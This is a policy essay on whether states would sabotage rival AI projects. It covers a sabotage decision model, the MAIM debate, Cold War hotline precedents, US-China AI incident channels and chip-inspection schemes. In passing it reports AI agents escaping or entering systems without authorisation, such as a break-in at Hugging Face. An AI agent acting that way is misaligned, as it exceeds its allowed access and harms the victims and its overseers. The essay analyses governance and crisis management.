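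These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Uncertainty about the programme gave Washington a possible reason to attack, but whether that reason was good enough depended on officials' estimates of the danger and the toll of a war. They badly misjudged both. The war lasted more than eight years and killed about 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

Saddam had reasons to be secretive even without a weapons programme. He wanted Iran to think he was stronger than he was, and he feared that inspectors would pass on information his enemies could use. AI developers also have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods from competitors, so a foreign government should not treat a refusal to explain as proof of a hidden breakthrough.

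Deterrence is harder with AI than it was with Iraq. A state can have nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to weapons grade. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general training, so a government that gave up all such training to reassure its rivals would also give up much of its AI industry.

### How sure a government would have to be

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the decision to use force depends on the evidence. A state gains by sabotaging its rival if:

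s × q × D > c

Here q is the probability that the rival has broken through, D is the share of its own power that the state would then lose, s is the chance that sabotage prevents that loss, and c is what the state loses by carrying out sabotage, including through retaliation. The state loses c even if it was wrong about the breakthrough.

Suppose the state would lose 40 percent of its power (D = 0.4), sabotage works half the time (s = 0.5), and the harm to the state from attempting it is 0.15. The state should then act only if the probability q is above 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 75 percent. In the earlier worked example, a single alarm raised the probability to only 25 percent. At that level, the expected benefit of sabotage is 0.05, a third of the harm.

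Two independent alarms would raise the probability to 84 percent and the expected benefit to 0.168, just enough to justify sabotage. But if both reports came from the same engineer's remark, the probability is still 25 percent. Officials would then expect a net gain of about 0.02 when they should expect a net loss of 0.10. An analyst who checks where the second report came from might prevent this mistake.

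The result is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change from the example | Certainty needed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Sabotage works 80 percent of the time | 47% |
| The state would lose 80 percent of its power | 38% |
| Sabotage costs only 0.05 | 25% |
| Sabotage prevents only half of the loss | No level is enough |
| A 5 percent chance of losing everything in retaliation is added to the cost | 100% |

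Sabotage that seems low-risk is the most worrying case, because a single alarm brings officials to the threshold for acting. They may underestimate the expected loss from covert sabotage because they don't expect anyone to find out who did it. If there is a 25 percent chance that the victim will find out, and the state would then lose another 0.4, the expected loss rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.15. The state again needs to be 75 percent sure.

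Waiting can also be better than acting, even when the evidence is good. Suppose the probability really is 84 percent, and a reliable source will say in two weeks whether the breakthrough is real, by which time the chance that sabotage works will have fallen from 50 to 45 percent. Acting now has an expected gain of 0.018. Waiting, and then acting only if the source confirms the breakthrough, has an expected gain of 0.84 × (0.45 × 0.4 − 0.15), or about 0.025. If the rival's breakout time is very short, though, the chance of success may fall too fast for the state to wait.

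In practice, q and s tend to move in opposite directions. Before a breakthrough, sabotage might still prevent it, but there is little evidence that it is coming. Once a rival is using a new model, the evidence is much better, but the rival may already have copies in several places. A government might therefore never be sure enough to act while sabotage could still work.

The model also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If rivals know that a state will not act below 75 percent, they can race in secret whenever they expect suspicion to stay below that level. More of them may then do so, making each alarm more likely to be real. This is the best argument against simply telling governments to demand strong evidence, and it is close to Debs and Monteiro's point. But it is a stronger argument for better detection than for acting on weak evidence.

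In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises, q was effectively 100 percent. With the numbers in the first example, the participants' preference for stealing or disrupting the Chinese system would be reasonable.

### The argument for open threats of sabotage

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think states will sabotage threatening AI projects anyway, so it is better for everyone to know the rules. MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a rival with vastly more powerful AI threatens other states' survival, because the rival could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system could destroy them if it doesn't.

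They expect such a project to be easy to attack and hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it. A state should therefore assume that its project will fail if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that it needs no treaty to work as long as states recognise it.

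Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spying on the developer.
2. Covert sabotage that makes training go badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep a crisis from reaching that point, they want states to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better ways of disrupting AI projects by cyberattack, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes, and learn to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They advise states against fortifying their data centres, drawing on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,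 in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

The second step is hard to reconcile with the aim of avoiding misunderstandings. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But a developer whose model turns out badly for ordinary reasons may also suspect sabotage. Nobody blamed a foreign government when GPT-4.5 disappointed, but somebody probably would have if states had openly threatened to ruin one another's training runs.

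MAIM also needs AI companies to have good security, but not so good that rival states can't sabotage their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want the companies to be able to keep out terrorists and rogue employees, but don't think keeping out a superpower is realistic. Barnett and Scher likewise think a world governed by threats of sabotage would be stable only if states could both see and disrupt one another's projects. They rate the risk of war in that world as high, compared with medium if governments leave AI companies mostly alone. These ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

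### Red lines, credible threats and high stakes

*Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's detailed critique of MAIM, checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence drawn from earlier research and finds problems in three areas. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply covers all three.

The first problem is where to draw the red line, the point at which a state would respond. Hendrycks suggested a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI considers this dangerously late, because superintelligence might follow too quickly for anyone to react. Developers may also approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. And because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, a foreign government can't forbid progress in AI research without also forbidding progress in programming.

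MIRI also finds the proposal circular. States are supposed to threaten sabotage to win the right to inspect a rival's data centres, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect behavior. States could begin with vague red lines and clarify them through regular talks. As for the circular argument, Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with the spying and sabotage they can already carry out, and to add inspections later.

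The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. If hackers shut down the American power grid, everyone will know, and the only uncertainty will be about the response. But a state may not know whether a rival's hidden AI project has crossed the line. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could not settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

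The second problem is whether the threat is credible. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment persuades it that the retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mostly on denial, but MIRI thinks sabotage would usually cause only a delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. If denial fails, states would have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

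Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push the rival towards safer ones, and protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time. If the rival fortified its data centres and refused to talk, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

This last inference is dangerous because a state that only fears sabotage would also fortify its data centres, especially after open threats. A developer may also tighten security because it is worried about its own model, as OpenAI did after the Astra alarm.

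The third problem MIRI raises is the size of the stakes. If leaders believe that the winner will dominate the world permanently, a delay or a lost investment may not deter them. Uncertainty could make them more cautious, or it could make them assume the worst and act first. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. Much depends on what leaders believe about D in the earlier model, because a higher value makes one state more willing to race and the other more willing to attack.

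MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to observe, and a state could act long before a breakthrough. This would mean losing or delaying many of AI's benefits, which is easier for MIRI to accept because it wants a halt anyway.

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a more basic objection to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that it gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, which left little reason to strike first. MAIM instead depends on each side being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently, but say MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standards of retaliation. That is fair as a matter of definition, but it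 leaves Mazarr's worry about stability mostly unanswered.

### Why some experts think an attack is unlikely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which fear of a rival's progress might lead to war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but its summary doesn't give a number.

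The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, bases its analysis on four variables, quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The first three correspond roughly to D, s and c in the model above. The fourth matters because a state that expects a war sooner or later has less to lose by starting one now.

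Both versions find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that already has AGI would know what it can do and might be able to use it in the attack. A state that is behind seems to have more to fear, but it would have to guess at the benefit and might face a stronger opponent. American officials who worry about a Chinese attack on a leading American laboratory should therefore also worry about what their own government might do if it were far ahead.

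#### The benefit is uncertain

China might not want to stop an American breakthrough. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders could let American companies take on the risks and expense of the breakthrough, then copy the results and put them to use faster. An attack would disrupt that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

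Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. If he is right, there may never be a moment when a state has to attack or accept permanent defeat. He has seen little sign that either government thinks such a moment is near. The events of 2026 partly fit his forecast, because AI has produced a series of serious but limited dangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the encryption findings. But the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining shows that some steps can be large.

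#### The targets are dispersed

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mueller also thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry make it hard to attack effectively. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they see large data centres and fragile chip supply chains as easy targets.

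Each side may be right about a different aim. Destroying a country's ability to develop AI would take a huge attack, but delaying one company's largest training run might take only a small one. A delay is worth much less, though, and China could disrupt the wrong company because so many American developers are close to the frontier.

#### The target has nuclear weapons

Thirty years after his paper on war, Fearon returned to power shifts in an essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another, because that would require either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence.

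A successful first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time, while the defender could add decoys and change its plans at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from delivering nuclear weapons in some other way. As Fearon notes, North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

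Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If that is right, a rival's AI breakthrough would reduce a nuclear-armed state's power much less than supporters of MAIM fear, and an attack on the rival's data centres would still carry a risk of nuclear retaliation.

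This argument is strongest on invasion and applies less to a rival that uses AI to dominate the world economy or break into computer networks without sending troops. Fearon also accepts that a state could gain a large, temporary advantage in conventional war if it could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own. The December encryption findings make that somewhat easier to imagine, although they do not affect some of the safeguards he had in mind, such as printed tables of random codes.

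A historical case supports his view. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme by force. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The shift in power they feared took place, but it did not lead to war between the two countries.

#### Leaders may not agree

These arguments are all about what AI can do, but leaders will act on what they believe it can do, and even a completely mistaken belief could start a war. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to stop working.

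Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice in whether to tell leaders how powerful AI may become. Doing so could help them prepare, but the RAND study suggests that it could also make preventive attack more likely. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. He admits that the government has limited influence over how AGI is portrayed, because AI companies have strong reasons to make it sound as powerful as possible to investors.

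Clark's newsletter also reports RAND's advice to spread AI development across many well-protected data centres, so that an attacker could not stop it by hitting a few. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable. Resilience makes sabotage less likely to work and, unlike a threat, doesn't depend on judging correctly whether a rival has made a breakthrough. But if one state became much more resilient than the other, it might feel safer making a bid for dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

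The low estimates also apply better to war than to sabotage. Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest attacks to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Small, deniable operations look safer and cheaper, and the threat of retaliation does little to stop an attacker who doesn't expect to be identified. He advises governments not to attempt one against a serious rival unless they are ready for the consequences if the rival finds out.

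## Notification, hotlines and inspection between states

Suppose Chinese officials have found an American company's test file in a port's control system and must decide whether it is the start of an attack. The US government could notify them that the file came from a company's agent. If the two countries have a hotline, the Chinese officials could ask whether the agent entered other ports and whether it is still running. If the countries have agreed on inspection, an inspector the Chinese trust could check the company's records.

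Notification, hotlines and inspection help at different points between an alarm and an incident. Notification gives analysts an innocent explanation before they settle on a hostile one. A hotline helps once leaders are worried and need an answer within hours. Inspection is slower, but it lets each side check what the other says.

### What the nuclear powers agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, not telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, and leaders had time to think before they replied.

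The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake, the US Navy sent planes towards it. Johnson told Kosygin what the planes were for, so that Soviet officers would not think the United States was joining the war. Soviet ships nearby could also watch the planes.

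An agreement that the two countries signed on September 30, 1971 is the closest precedent for an AI alarm. Each side promised to notify the other:

- immediately, of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war
- immediately, if its own missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create the same risk
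- in advance, of planned missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side had to act in a way that made misinterpretation less likely and could ask the other for information.

The promise about warning systems is unusual because it requires a state to report what it thinks it sees, even if it has done nothing. The other state can then answer that the objects are not its missiles. In AI, the equivalent would be for one government to tell another that someone seems to be interfering with a training run, and to ask whether the other government knows anything about it. If states openly threatened sabotage, as supporters of MAIM propose, they would need to send such messages more often.

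The known false alarms suggest that neither side took this promise very seriously. In November 1979, training data in an American warning computer made a large Soviet attack appear to be under way. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Carter days later, after the press had reported it. There is no public sign that Moscow told Washington about the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled. Staff decided fairly quickly that both alarms were false, so each government could argue that no risk remained to report.

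The Chernobyl disaster led to a broader agreement. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union made no public announcement for almost three days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the radiation and at first suspected their own plant. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires a country to immediately tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger people there. The country first reports what happened, when and where, then sends details of the cause and likely development as they become available.

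The convention also covers accidents at private companies' facilities and requires contact points that are always available. Both rules would suit AI. But a state can still stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that researchers later traced to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so it is debatable whether the convention required a notice.

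Even a timely notice can fail. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox in Australia was a much less dangerous example of the same problem.

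### When nobody answers

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it was for spying, and China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. That day, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

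The two defence ministries had agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008, so this was not a technical failure. American officials tend to see a hotline as something to use when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have often treated contact as a benefit of good relations and have withdrawn it in protest. Some Chinese experts also worry that crisis hotlines encourage Americans to take more risks near China's coast, and compare them to seat belts that encourage people to drive faster. That worry is reasonable, but officials may still need a way to find out within an hour whether an attack has started.

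An AI channel should therefore work without a minister having to take a call. Duty officers could receive a written notice even while their leaders refused to speak to each other. In 2013, the US and Russia agreed to send notices about cyber incidents this way, through the centres that already exchanged nuclear messages. In October 2016, the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but outsiders cannot tell how much difference it made.

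Military contacts between the US and China have improved since 2023. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. But the two militaries still hadn't finished the accident-prevention memorandum that China had announced in September. Progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

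### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September. According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, prompted by concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to infrastructure. Presidents Trump and Xi approved an AI channel at their Washington summit a few days later.

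ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

Trump showed little interest in going further. Before the summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that the United States was too far ahead to share its advances, and that he and Xi had spent little time discussing AI apart from its new name.

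On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments set the next round of talks for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

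Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision and not to let AI authorise major operations by itself. China's foreign ministry mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems, according to Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds broader, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

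Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would count as a trigger under Triolo's description but not under Chan's.

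An unannounced breakthrough might pass neither. A company that finds a way to weaken encryption and keeps it on its own machines has not caused an incident in the ordinary sense. The new channel could therefore help after an agent escapes but leave a rival state guessing about the discoveries and emergency measures that are easiest to misread.

One clear advantage of running the channel through trade officials is that Bessent and He meet often and need each other's cooperation. But a dispute over tariffs could then cut off AI warnings too. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks meant to prevent accidents because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

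### The Security Council and Britain's plans for the G20

On September 23, two days before the Washington summit ended, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The council had discussed AI since 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He told the AI companies that their race was a choice and that they could slow down.

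The companies' leaders agreed that the danger was serious. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that no leader, company or nation could manage it alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to The Indian Express. Neither statement included a promise to report incidents to foreign governments.

The United States rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted countries to share good practice and build their own expertise instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation, including on emergency response, and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China supported international governance more than the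 United States did, but it didn't offer to open its laboratories to inspectors. The United States agreed to the channel with China that same week, so its objection to global rules does not rule out a narrow bilateral arrangement.

Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to seek international support for four safeguards. Mediafax names three of them: human control over what AI does, openness about possible risks and independent verification.

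Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, supported this effort at the Doha Forum on December 5. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* quotes her warning that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." She said the world could work with China on hotlines, incident reporting, testing and the principle that humans stay in control, according to HotNews.ro's *Șefa MI6 a ieșit din umbră doar pentru a doua oară* (2026). Spy chiefs rarely ask rivals to tell each other more, but reliable notice would make MI6's work easier, because it would have to explain a sudden Chinese move to ministers.

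The G20 has a practical advantage over the G7 because China is a member, but it usually works by consensus and cannot send inspectors or compel members to act. Britain could probably get agreement on contact points and a standard form for reporting incidents, since these would require little of members. Independent verification will be much harder, because the United States would have to accept something very close to what it rejected at the Security Council. Britain's resources are also modest. Metreweli said that companies spend about $2 trillion a year on AI, while Britain's AI Security Institute receives £80 million, according to Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026).

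### What an AI notification would contain

A notice about an escaped agent could follow the 1986 convention, with the basic facts first and the explanation later. Most of what the victim needs immediately gives away very little:

| Information | How the victim would use it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent entered, and which systems | To find the break-in in its own records | Very little |
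| What the agent copied, changed or left behind | To repair the damage and rule out sabotage | Very little |
| Whether the agent is still running, and who can stop it | To decide whether to disconnect anything | Very little |
| What task the company had given the agent | To judge the motive | Some of the company's plans |
| How the agent got in, and which model it used | To close the gap and look for similar break-ins | What the model can do |

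The information in the first three rows could be sent within hours, even if the company doesn't yet know why the agent did it. The victim can check most of these points against its own records, so it doesn't have to trust the sender on them.

A notice about a discovery is harder to write, because even a vague one confirms that there is something to find. In the encryption case, a notice could have named the kinds of system at risk and their replacements without giving the method, the model, the computing used or the date. This would have answered some of the European complaints about missing information.

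A notice explaining a government's own emergency measures might be the most useful kind, and it would reveal the least because it would not need to describe the model. If Washington put guards around a data centre after a safety test, it could tell Beijing that the company was securing a model and that American forces were not on alert. This resembles the duty to avoid misinterpretation in the 1971 agreement. It could also stop each side from copying the other's precautions and then seeing the copied measures as a threat.

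A state could also commit itself to details without revealing them. It would write a full account of an incident, add a long string of random characters and send its rival only a hash of the combined text. If it later released the account and the random characters, the rival could check that the text had not changed since the notice. The random characters would prevent the kind of guessing that exposed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper in November. But the original account could still be false, even if the hash matched.

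### Who would send it

A government must learn of an AI incident before it can notify another state. Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the system. The United States has no general federal requirement for AI companies to report such incidents. Under California's rules, companies report to a state office that has no role in diplomacy.

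If a company waits for its government to approve every message, the victim of a break-in may lose days. If the company writes directly to a rival state, officials there may suspect that the letter is a cover story, and the company may worry about breaking export controls. As a reasonable compromise, the company could send the basic facts to its own government and to a fixed technical contact in the victim's country at the same time. Its government would then confirm within a day that it knew about the notice and had not ordered the break-in.

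Only a government can provide that confirmation. It would also discourage lying, because a state that once gave false assurances would find it harder to get anyone to believe the next one. As a simpler starting point, Egan and colleagues at CNAS recommended that the United States discuss with other countries, including adversaries, best practices for responding to AI incidents in real time.

### What inspectors could check

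Most proposals for inspection start with computing, because chips and data centres are easier to count than ideas. Yonadav Shavit set out one of the most detailed schemes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
2. Each chip regularly stores a short fingerprint of the model it is helping to train, and the developer keeps records of the whole training run.
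3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the recorded training to see whether they produce the same results.

The inspectors would not have to take the model away, which should make the scheme easier for a company to accept. Its weakness is that small projects are hard to find. Suppose a country has 2.5 million advanced chips, and a forbidden training run uses 25,000 of them, or 1 percent. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, and a check always exposes a chip that took part, then:

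P(inspectors find the run) = 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

Inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding the training run. If a better training method cuts the run to a fiftieth of the size, or 500 chips, the same inspection has only about a 6 percent chance of finding it. The inspectors would have to check about 15,000 chips to get back to 95 percent.

Inspectors could thus give a rival good evidence that no very large training run had taken place, or that a company was keeping a promise to pause one. Power records could help verify a pause, since idle chips use much less electricity. But these checks would not show how capable a model was, which would require testing the model itself. A neutral team could run an agreed test and report only whether the model passed, but even that result would give a rival some idea of how far behind it was.

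Past inspections worked best with large objects. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each country kept inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other for 13 years to check what came out. A trained model would be harder to check this way because it can leave a building on a few storage drives.

Leaders also have to be willing to believe a reassuring result. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

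### Cheap talk, leaks and the American refusal

Critics can fairly say that a message costs nothing to send and that a state hiding a breakthrough will deny it. Suppose officials think there is a 25 percent chance that a rival has one. A rival without a breakthrough always denies having one, and a rival with one denies it 90 percent of the time. After a denial, the probability falls only to about 23 percent:

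P(breakthrough | denial) = (0.90 × 0.25) / (0.90 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.23

In a hypothetical case where inspectors would find a real breakthrough 60 percent of the time and never report one by mistake, a clean inspection would lower the probability of a breakthrough from 25 to about 12 percent. This illustrates why a bare denial is such weak evidence. A notice that the other side can check, such as the time and place of a break-in, is much stronger evidence.

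Spying makes a government's account of a real accident harder to believe. On December 4, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to enter American government networks, including some used by the CIA and FBI. The Chinese embassy replied that China opposes hacking and objects to smears, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Governments will not use a hotline to confess to espionage. If Beijing later said truthfully that a Chinese company's agent had escaped, American officials would remember the earlier denials. This is a good reason for governments to give technical facts first and assurances about motive later.

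The risk of leaks depends on what the message contains. Triolo thinks that how long the US-China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Officials could agree beforehand on a short list of facts to share, so that nobody has to decide during an emergency how much to reveal about a model. Spies may also learn more than any notice would tell them. Security reviews mentioned in the Straits Times article reportedly found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems.

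American opposition to international controls is the hardest obstacle to inspection, and no technical design can remove it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. Washington has already accepted notification and hotlines in principle. If McGuire is right, Britain would do better to press for those first than to make them depend on a verification deal.

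American and Chinese officials could start with a monthly drill in which they send each other a notice about an imaginary escaped agent and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. Operators of the Moscow-Washington hotline have long sent each other test messages every hour so they would notice a broken connection before a crisis.
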